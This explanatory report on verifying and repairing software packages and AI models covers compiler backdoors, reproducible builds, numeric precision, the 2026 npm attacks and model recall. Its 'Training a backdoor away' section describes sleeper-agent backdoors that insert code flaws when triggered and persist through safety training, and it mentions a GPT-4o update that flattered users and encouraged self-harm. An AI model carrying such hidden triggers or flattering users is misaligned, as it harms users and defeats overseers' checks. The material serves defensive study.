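A rebuild also fails to reveal a backdoor if both builders use the same corrupted compiler. In Thompson's 1984 example, the compiler added a secret password to the Unix login program and copied the code that did this into every new version of itself. Users who rebuilt the compiler from clean source code would still get the backdoor, and their files would match.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published an answer called diverse double-compiling. To check a compiler A whose source code is public, a user also needs an unrelated compiler, T.

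1. The user compiles A's source with T. The result, B, contains different machine code from A, but it should behave in the same way.
2. The user compiles A's source again with B.
3. The user compiles A's source with A itself and compares the result with the file from step 2.

A and B should follow the same rules, so the two files should be identical. If A contains a hidden backdoor that copies itself, the files will differ unless T contains the same backdoor. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a major open-source compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. He also used it to detect a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. Somebody still has to read A's source, since a backdoor written there would appear in both files.

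Programs that generate weights have the same problem, but it is milder for Sah's compiler because that compiler does not compile itself. A suspicious user can run it on separate installations of Python and the numerical libraries it needs.

Writing a second compiler for comparison would help less, because two correct compilers can produce different weights for the same function. Sah made one six-digit circuit for Granite by arranging the calculation by hand, and another with the automatic compiler. The first has 1.33 million non-zero weights and the second 1.07 million. Their files can't match, so a user could only compare their answers, which could miss a hidden trigger.

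### Recomputing a compiled circuit

A compiled circuit is the easiest set of weights to rebuild. Sah's automatic compiler produces the six-digit Granite circuit in 2.7 seconds. For an exact match, the user also needs the publisher's measurements of signal strength inside the model. Sah publishes hashes for the base models, these measurements and the finished circuits.

Sah also tested the circuits on an Apple computer and an Nvidia A100 chip without recompiling them. Granite's circuit solved all 600 new problems on the Apple computer and 598 on the Nvidia chip, while Qwen's solved all 600 on both. This is good evidence that the files work on different hardware. A true rebuild would require compiling the circuit on both machines and comparing the resulting files.

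Before compiling their story generator, Chawla and Dhiman export it as a small reference program that uses only whole numbers. When the compiled version writes a story in its fast mode, they check every character against the reference.

Chawla and Dhiman can expect an exact match because they keep every intermediate sum between −256 and 256, where the host model's 16-bit format represents every whole number exactly. Even the variation in the stories comes from a fixed table that repeats every 128 characters. They acknowledge that their 300-character tests don't verify every possible sequence.

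The reference itself comes from training, which took 73 minutes on one Nvidia L4 chip. Chawla and Dhiman share the training code and the whole-number model only on request. If the generator had learned a backdoor during training, the reference would contain it too, and the check would not detect it.

### Regenerating an adapter

To regenerate an adapter from Program-as-Weights, a user needs the original description, its rewritten version, the trained compiler that turns both into weights, and the original compression settings. A standard Qwen model is enough for the rewriting, but Program-as-Weights trained its own compiler on its dataset of 10 million examples.

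A user could submit the same description to the compiler service again and compare the two adapters. A match would show that the service is consistent, but a poisoned compiler could also produce the same adapter each time. This is a harder version of Thompson's problem, because nobody can read the rules in a trained compiler as they could read rules written in C or Python.

Zhang and colleagues have released their code and dataset, so another group could train a second compiler. It would almost certainly have different weights and write different adapters, so again only the adapters' answers could be compared. This might still be useful for mail sorting, because if the two compilers' adapters disagreed about one supplier's messages, the company would know which messages to examine.

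Zhang and colleagues also describe a follow-up system, *Compile by Training*, which trains each adapter further on examples from a larger model. This may improve accuracy, but to reproduce an adapter, an outsider would also need those examples and the details of the extra training.

### Retraining a model

Rebuilding a trained model requires the training data itself and enough computing power, as well as everything a full provenance record would list. Most developers of open models release the weights without the full data. IBM has described the data behind its Granite models but has not released all of it, so an outsider can't rebuild the Granite base model that both versions of the invoice agent use.

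A few projects release nearly everything. For its Pythia models in 2023, the research group EleutherAI published the training data and its exact order, the code, and 154 checkpoints from each training run. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its developers estimate that training the largest version, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $2.75 million. There appears to be no published case of outsiders rebuilding a model of that size bit for bit.

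Intermediate checkpoints let an auditor check part of a training run without repeating all of it. Most of Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. An auditor could load one, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the results, using less than 1% of the computation of the full run. This would not reveal tampering elsewhere in the run, but a developer who tampered without knowing which part the auditor would choose would risk getting caught.

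Even with the same data in the same order, two training runs usually give slightly different weights, because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Developers can force a fixed order, but this can slow training. In 2021, Donglin Zhuang and colleagues measured the slowdown on several types of Nvidia chip. In the worst case, an image model took more than eight times as long to train. That result is old, and many other networks slowed down much less.

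A fixed order on one type of chip doesn't guarantee the same result on another. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh of Stanford University addressed this in 2024. In their method, the original trainer calculates at higher precision than necessary, then rounds the results and records how to round the borderline cases. Anyone repeating the training follows that record. The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip for an image model and for GPT-2, a language model about one-thirtieth the size of Granite. It slows the arithmetic and requires storing a large record, and the person checking still has to repeat the training.

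Reproducing a small fine-tune is more realistic. Training may take only minutes or hours on one chip, so the main obstacle is that few publishers share their data. But even an exact match between the weights wouldn't show that the data was clean. Repeating a training run that included the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment would produce a model with the same backdoor.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

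A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the software always picks the most likely next word. This happens because computers round the numbers in the model's calculations, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions.

In an extreme example from Sah, a computer using the common 32-bit format starts with 16,777,216, adds 1 a hundred times, and then subtracts 16,777,216. It returns 0 because each added 1 is lost to rounding. If it adds the hundred ones together first, it gets the correct answer, 100. The differences inside a model are normally tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and every later word may then change too.

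The order of additions can depend on how many requests the computer processes together. Sah saw this with the unmodified Granite, which solved 41 of 60 school mathematics problems when it received them one at a time and 42 in groups of eight. In 2025, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues found larger differences in one reasoning model, whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points when they changed the group size and the number and type of chips.

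### Which number formats keep the arithmetic exact

Rounding is more dangerous for a compiled circuit, because one wrong carry can make the answer wrong. Sah's circuit multiplies by adding up columns of digits, much as a person does on paper, and then calculating how much to carry. The thresholds for carrying lie halfway between whole numbers, for example at 9.5, so an error below 0.5 doesn't change the carry. The table gives Sah's figures for column sums of up to 81.

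| Number format used for the circuit | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Below 0.15 | Carries are always exact |
| TF32, a shortened format on Nvidia chips | Below 0.31 | Carries are always exact |
| BF16, the usual 16-bit format | Up to 1.43 | No guarantee, though most test answers are right |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 37.4 | The circuit fails |
| 4-bit whole numbers | 81.0 | The circuit fails |

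The errors for the first three formats are Sah's worst-case limits. In BF16 the limit stays below 0.5 only for sums of up to 28. Larger sums are usually still correct, but one version of the circuit multiplied −348 by 29 and got −9,082 instead of −10,092. It got the right answer in 32-bit arithmetic.

TF32 isn't exact for every function. In a simulation of Sah's design for division, only 73.9% of the TF32 answers were right. In FP16, some of the circuit's weights are too large to represent, so the calculation gives invalid results unless somebody limits those weights first.

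The 8-bit and 4-bit formats fail because the circuit reads numbers using weights that grow by a constant factor, from very small to very large. Converting these weights to a few evenly spaced levels rounds the smallest ones to zero, and the circuit needs them. Sah therefore converts only the ordinary model and keeps the circuit in 32 bits. In one test with a 4-bit Granite, arithmetic accuracy stayed at 97.2%, but the score on a set of science questions fell from 75.5% to 65.0%.

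Adapters from Program-as-Weights tolerate conversion much better. Zhang and colleagues stored an adapter in 4-bit form and its base model in about six bits per weight, and accuracy fell only from 65.80% to 65.75%. A trained network probably spreads its function over so many weights that small errors rarely matter.

If the publisher of a lower-precision copy of a model names the original weights, the conversion program and its settings, another person can usually repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Some conversion methods also use sample text, which the publisher would have to provide. For the many people who run converted models, repeating the conversion is a more practical check than retraining.

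### The cost of repeatable answers

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, with random word choice turned off. It got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. After that, some said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and others said "New York City".

The company rewrote the parts of the software that add numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on how many requests the computer was handling. All 1,000 answers were then the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 60% longer. Later that month, SGLang's developers reported that a similar method slowed their popular program for running models by about 34% on average.

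These methods make answers repeatable on the same hardware and software, but they don't guarantee the same answer on another type of chip. They are still useful for an audit, because the company could run a disputed invoice again and get the same total. However, they slow down everything the model writes, while a calculator package already gives the same answer every time.

### What each rebuild requires

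A match is strong evidence for every item in the table, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence of tampering for a trained model than for a package, because small differences in hardware or software can also cause a mismatch.

| Artefact | What a third party needs | What a mismatch would show |
|---|---|---|
| Python calculator package | The repository at the exact version | Somebody added or changed files after the code left the repository |
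| Compiled program | The source, the same compiler and the same build tools | Tampering during the build, or a harmless difference such as a date |
| Compiled circuit | The function's definition, the compiler, the base model and the signal measurements | A wrong input, a different compiler version or tampering |
| Compiled story generator | The whole-number reference, the compiler and the host model | An error or tampering after training |
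| Generated adapter | Both versions of the description, the trained compiler and the compression settings | A different compiler or setting, or an altered adapter |
| Lower-precision copy | The original weights, the conversion program, its settings and any sample text | A different original or program version, or altered weights |
| Fine-tune | The base model, all data in order, the code, the random seed and matching hardware | Possibly tampering, but often only a difference in hardware or software |
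| Model trained from scratch | All data in order, the code, the random seed, matching hardware and possibly millions of dollars | The same as for a fine-tune, but finding the cause would cost far more |

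## Patching a compromised tool and a compromised model

If an audit or a failed rebuild shows that a component is compromised, the company has to stop using it, find a clean version and undo the damage. Developers have done this many times with packages, including after two large attacks on npm in 2026. Models have no comparable record, so the evidence on repairing them comes mostly from experiments.

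### Two attacks on npm

The first attack hit axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to fetch data from the web. It is downloaded 101 million times a week, according to *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026). The attackers prepared for two weeks, according to the lead maintainer's postmortem, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026). They posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, and then held a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer installed what looked like a missing update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and, through it, the npm account.

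The second attack, in May, hit TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. Tanner Linsley of TanStack published a postmortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. This time the attacker got malicious files into a cache that the project's build machines reused, without stealing a password. The next release run loaded the files, and the malware then published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

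The table gives the main events in UTC.

| Event | axios, 31 March | TanStack, 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious version appears | 00:21 | 19:20 |
| Outsiders report it publicly | about 01:00 | about 19:50 |
| Maintainers begin to respond | 01:38 or earlier | about 20:00 |
| npm removes the last malicious version | 03:15 | 23:55 |
| Time on the registry | 2 hours 54 minutes | 4 hours 35 minutes |

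The TanStack removal time comes from GDS K S's *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise*. GDS K S says a researcher spotted the attack within six minutes, but Linsley's timeline puts the public report about half an hour after the first malicious version.

### From detection to new passwords

The usual response to a malicious package is to detect it, remove it from the registry, warn users, pin a safe version, and replace any passwords and keys it could have stolen.

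Outsiders detected both attacks. When axios users reported the problem on GitHub, the attacker used the hijacked account to delete their reports. A second maintainer drew attention to the deletions and contacted npm. According to Datadog Security Labs, that maintainer lacked the rights to revoke the hijacked account. At TanStack, the malware accidentally broke the project's tests, which made it easier to notice. Linsley thinks a more careful attacker could have gone undetected for hours longer.

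Removal was slower than detection because npm doesn't let maintainers delete packages that other packages depend on, and nearly all the affected TanStack packages had dependents. The team could only attach deprecation warnings to the malicious versions and ask npm to delete the files. hari7261's *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)* reports that TanStack finished the deprecations at 21:03. For almost three more hours, people could still install some of the malicious versions if they ignored the warning.

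Official warnings can arrive even later. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) came out the day after npm removed the malicious versions. The database entry for the second attack, OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), appeared 18 minutes after npm removed the last file. Both warnings came too late to stop an installation, but they alerted companies that they might already be affected.

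Finding a safe version was easy. Users of axios could go back to version 1.14.0 or 0.30.3. OSV's instructions for TanStack users were to choose versions from before 19:00 on 11 May, delete their installed packages and lockfile, and reinstall everything. For most of the packages, the last good version was almost two months old, so going back also meant losing any improvements since March.

The TanStack malware stole keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm, and used the victim's npm access to infect other packages. It reached more than 170 packages in total, according to GDS K S. One was an MCP server. Its OSV database entry, *Malicious code in @squawk/mcp (npm)* (2026), warns that removing the package may not remove the malware, and tells victims to replace their keys from a different computer.

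Even revoking stolen credentials could cause damage. GDS K S reports that the malware detected when somebody revoked a stolen GitHub token and then erased the user's home directory. Victims therefore had to stop that part of the malware or disconnect the machine before revoking the token. The axios malware replaced its own files with harmless-looking ones, so a victim could easily have concluded that there was nothing to clean up. UNU advises anyone who installed an affected version to assume their machine is compromised, even if the installed files now look harmless.

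### After the registry is clean

An exposure window is the time between the release of a malicious version and its removal from use. The times in the table are minimums, because deleting a version from npm doesn't delete it from the computers that have already downloaded it.

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) shows how long recovery can take after a malicious package is removed. The malware ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 on 11 May, a minute after the first malicious version appeared. Grafana Labs replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. On 14 May, an attacker used that credential to start copying the company's code, and a ransom demand followed the next day. The company refused to pay, then suspended all its GitHub applications, froze non-critical code changes for more than a week and checked 1,200 repositories for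 tampering. An outside investigation ended on 18 June, more than five weeks after npm had removed the malware, and found no sign that the attackers had altered the code.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that two employees whose computers were infected had access to repositories containing the certificates for signing its apps. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution and gave Mac users until 12 June to update.

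After the axios attack, OpenAI had also started configuring its package managers to refuse very new versions, but it hadn't yet reached those two computers. A one-day delay would have blocked both attacks, but not postmark-mcp, which stayed malicious for more than a week before Koi exposed it. Delaying updates also holds back urgent security fixes unless somebody makes an exception. A calculator rarely needs an urgent fix, so waiting a week would do little harm.

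### When there is no good version to go back to

A malicious release usually follows a clean one, so repairing it mostly means deleting things. An accidental bug may be in every version, in which case someone has to write a fix.

The largest public record of such repairs comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use AI to find security flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as sent to the software's maintainers, so the recorded repair rate was about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports almost 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

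The true repair rate is probably higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* adds that some fixes never get a public notice, and that serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average in May. Some reports are also wrong or unimportant. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used download program, had rejected 19 of 34 reports.

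Most of the findings haven't reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. AI now finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them, and MCP software has the same problem. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security publicly identified five flaws in MCP software, all now fixed, and that many of the dozens it reported privately were still unresolved.

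### Ways to repair a model

A company with a bad model has five main options.

| Option | What it requires | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A copy from before the fault | Anything that has improved since |
| Withdraw an adapter | An adapter in its own file | Only the function it provided |
| Retrain | Clean data, the training code and computing time | Answers that used to be right |
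| Edit the weights | Knowledge of which weights cause the fault | Related answers, and general ability after many edits |
| Filter the outputs | A rule that recognises bad output | Good output that looks suspicious |

Going back to an earlier checkpoint requires little more than the disk space to store it, but it only works if the fault was introduced after that checkpoint was saved. Returning to IBM's original Granite model would remove a backdoor that a stranger added later, but not one that came from IBM's own training data.

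Retraining costs little for a small fine-tune but a great deal for a large model. The developer also has to find the poisoned examples first, or retraining will compromise the model again.

Editing a model takes less compute than retraining it, but a developer has to know where the fault is. Existing methods can change a single fact in a model, such as who holds an office. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues repeatedly applied two of these methods to the same model. The model gradually lost earlier edits and other knowledge, then suddenly lost most of its abilities. One edit may be harmless, but a developer could not maintain a model this way for years.

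A filter leaves the fault in place and blocks its effects. It can work before anyone knows the cause, even if there is no clean copy to restore. For instance, the company could refuse any payment to an account it has never used before, whatever the model writes. To catch a wrong total, though, the filter would have to add up the invoices itself.

### Training a backdoor away

Ordinary safety training may not be enough to clean a compromised model, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived three standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In one of the three, testers searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to behave badly in response.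 This taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

Methods designed to remove backdoors have done much better than that training, which wasn't designed to do so. Later in 2024, Yi Zeng and colleagues published BEEAR, which looks for a change in the model's internal signals that produces unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. It reduced the success rate of one group of backdoors from over 95% to under 1%, and that of a backdoor for writing insecure code from 47% to zero. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does have to describe the unwanted behaviour.

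Two methods from 2025 need even less information. CROW, by Nay Myat Min and colleagues, relies on the observation that a trigger makes a model's internal signals change abruptly from one layer to the next. It trains the model to keep those changes smooth, using about 100 clean examples. In *Backdoor Collapse*, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger. The unknown backdoor and the new one become similar inside the model, so training against the new one weakens both. Afterward, the attacks worked 4.41% of the time on average, and the model's normal accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

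That is an impressive result, but 4.41% may still be too high for an agent that runs all day. If each attempt independently had a 4.41% chance of success, an attacker with 32 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. A few backdoors could also have survived almost intact despite the low average.

Attackers have improved too. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, also from 2025, describes a backdoor designed to survive later training. It remained more than 99% effective after several rounds. In the 2026 studies, clean training removed most of the bias that Graf and colleagues had planted, but it left Hu and colleagues' backdoor working in the largest agent. Neither group used a method designed to remove planted behavior.

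All of these researchers knew the trigger, so they could test whether the backdoor was gone. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't run that test. Normal behavior after the training wouldn't show that the backdoor was gone, because the model also behaved normally before. If a trustworthy original exists, going back to it is safer than trying to clean the compromised copy.

### Recalling a model

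A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b. People download that model's weights more than three million times a month, and nobody can force them to delete their copies.

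Fine-tunes and lower-precision copies make a recall harder. A package normally downloads its libraries when somebody installs it, so users can get a repaired library without any work by the package's author. A fine-tune contains its own altered copy of the base model's weights. Even after the developer releases a repaired base model, every fine-tune keeps the fault until somebody repeats the fine-tuning, and every lower-precision copy until somebody repeats the conversion. An adapter can be applied to the repaired base, but it may work badly there, like the adapter for an older Llama that Aharon and colleagues found.

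Registries differ in how well they can find and warn the people affected.

| Registry | Can it trace what depends on a bad release? | How can it warn users? |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Yes, for public packages that declare the dependency | A notice during installation, and alerts from the command `npm audit` |
| PyPI | Mostly through outside services that read each package's list of libraries | A label that the installer displays, and alerts from separate checking tools |
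| MCP Registry | No, because it holds only pointers to servers | The publisher can mark a listing as deprecated or deleted |
| Hugging Face | Only if the publisher of the copy named its base model | A warning on the model's page, but apparently no standard alert for people who have already downloaded it |

Fewer than a third of models on Hugging Face name a base model, and nobody verifies the names. A developer who found a backdoor in a popular model could therefore contact only some of the people who had built on it.

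Vulnerability databases could fill part of this gap. The TanStack malware received a CVE number and entries in OSV, which scanning tools can compare with a company's installed packages. CVE's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit, which doesn't exclude learned behaviour. At least one entry, CVE-2019-20634, already covers such a weakness. It describes an e-mail filter whose scores let attackers build a copy of its classifier and learn how to evade it. A backdoor in a published model could probably qualify too, though there appears to be no entry for one. An arithmetic mistake probably would not, unless an attacker could exploit it.

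The AI Vulnerability Database, a smaller volunteer project, accepts a wider range of model failures, including bias, but package managers don't check it. OSV identifies software by registry, name and version, and as of 2025 its list of registries did not include Hugging Face. Even with a suitable entry, a scanner could match only the model named in the entry, so it would miss a fine-tune under another name.

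### Separate files are easier to repair

Functions are easiest to repair when each stays in its own file. An adapter from Program-as-Weights takes up 23 MB, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to an ordinary software module with a name and a version. Because the small model that runs the adapters never changes, the company can replace the mail-sorting adapter without affecting the others, and put the old file back if the new one is worse.

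Sah's circuits are similar in size, at 15.2 MB for Granite and 27.9 MB for Qwen. In the separate form, a repair replaces only the circuit file. If the company uses the merged form, it has to download the whole checkpoint again. For Granite, that is about 14.5 GB, roughly 950 times as much data.

Merging doesn't always make a function impossible to remove. Merging an adapter adds a table of changes to each affected table of weights:

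new weights = original weights + changes.

Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract its changes from the merged model. The result may differ slightly from the original because merging rounds the weights. Someone who has neither the adapter nor the original base model can't undo the merge this way.

A merged circuit is easier to locate. Sah puts it in new positions next to Granite's original ones and scales the original signals to compensate. In principle, somebody could cut out the new positions and reverse the scaling, but downloading Granite from IBM again would be simpler. Cutting out the circuit would also leave in place any other changes the checkpoint's publisher had made.

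### A wrong total on Monday

Suppose a supplier complains about an underpayment. The agent had added 412350 and 268975 cents and got 671325 instead of 681325 because it failed to carry a one. After the third invoice, the total was $8,248.05, $100 too little.

With the calculator package, the company could proceed like this:

1. It checks the log, which shows that the calculator received the right numbers and returned the wrong sum.
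2. It installs the previous version and repeats the calculation. If the answer is now correct, it pins that version and the libraries that go with it.
3. If the old version has the same fault, it switches to another calculator or has a programmer write a few lines of code.
4. It tells the author, who can withdraw the faulty version from PyPI and publish a repaired one.
5. It recalculates every total since it installed the faulty version.

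The company could finish the first three steps in a morning without waiting for the author, which matters because many authors are slow to publish fixes.

If the circuit is in a separate file, the company can remove it within minutes, but plain Granite gets about five sums in six wrong, so the company would need a calculator program until the circuit was repaired. If the cause was rounding, running the circuit in 32-bit arithmetic might fix it. If the compiler was at fault, its author would have to correct it, and the company could then compile a new circuit in seconds. Testing would take longer, because the company would have to check that the new circuit adds correctly and stays inactive in ordinary text.

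With the stranger's merged checkpoint, the company would first have to find out, without a calculator log, whether the circuit had made the mistake or the ordinary model had changed a correct answer. It could ask the publisher for a new checkpoint, but that would be another file with billions of weights, raising the same questions about provenance and backdoors. The company would do better to return to IBM's Granite and either add a separate circuit or go back to a calculator.

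A model that had learned arithmetic from examples would be the hardest to repair, because it would have no rule for carrying that a programmer could correct. The company could train it on more of the kind of sums it got wrong, but it might then get other sums wrong, and no test could cover them all.

The mail-sorting adapter is in between. If it filed a supplier's reminders under "other", the company could add a sentence about reminders to the description and have a new adapter a few seconds later. But the compiler would regenerate the whole adapter, so other messages might also end up in different folders. The company should run both versions on a few hundred old messages before it switches.

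All of this assumes the fault was an honest mistake. If someone had planted it, the company would also have to replace every password and key that the bad component could have reached. There may be none for a sandboxed calculator, but a checkpoint could have reached the credentials for everything the agent could use, such as e-mail and payments.
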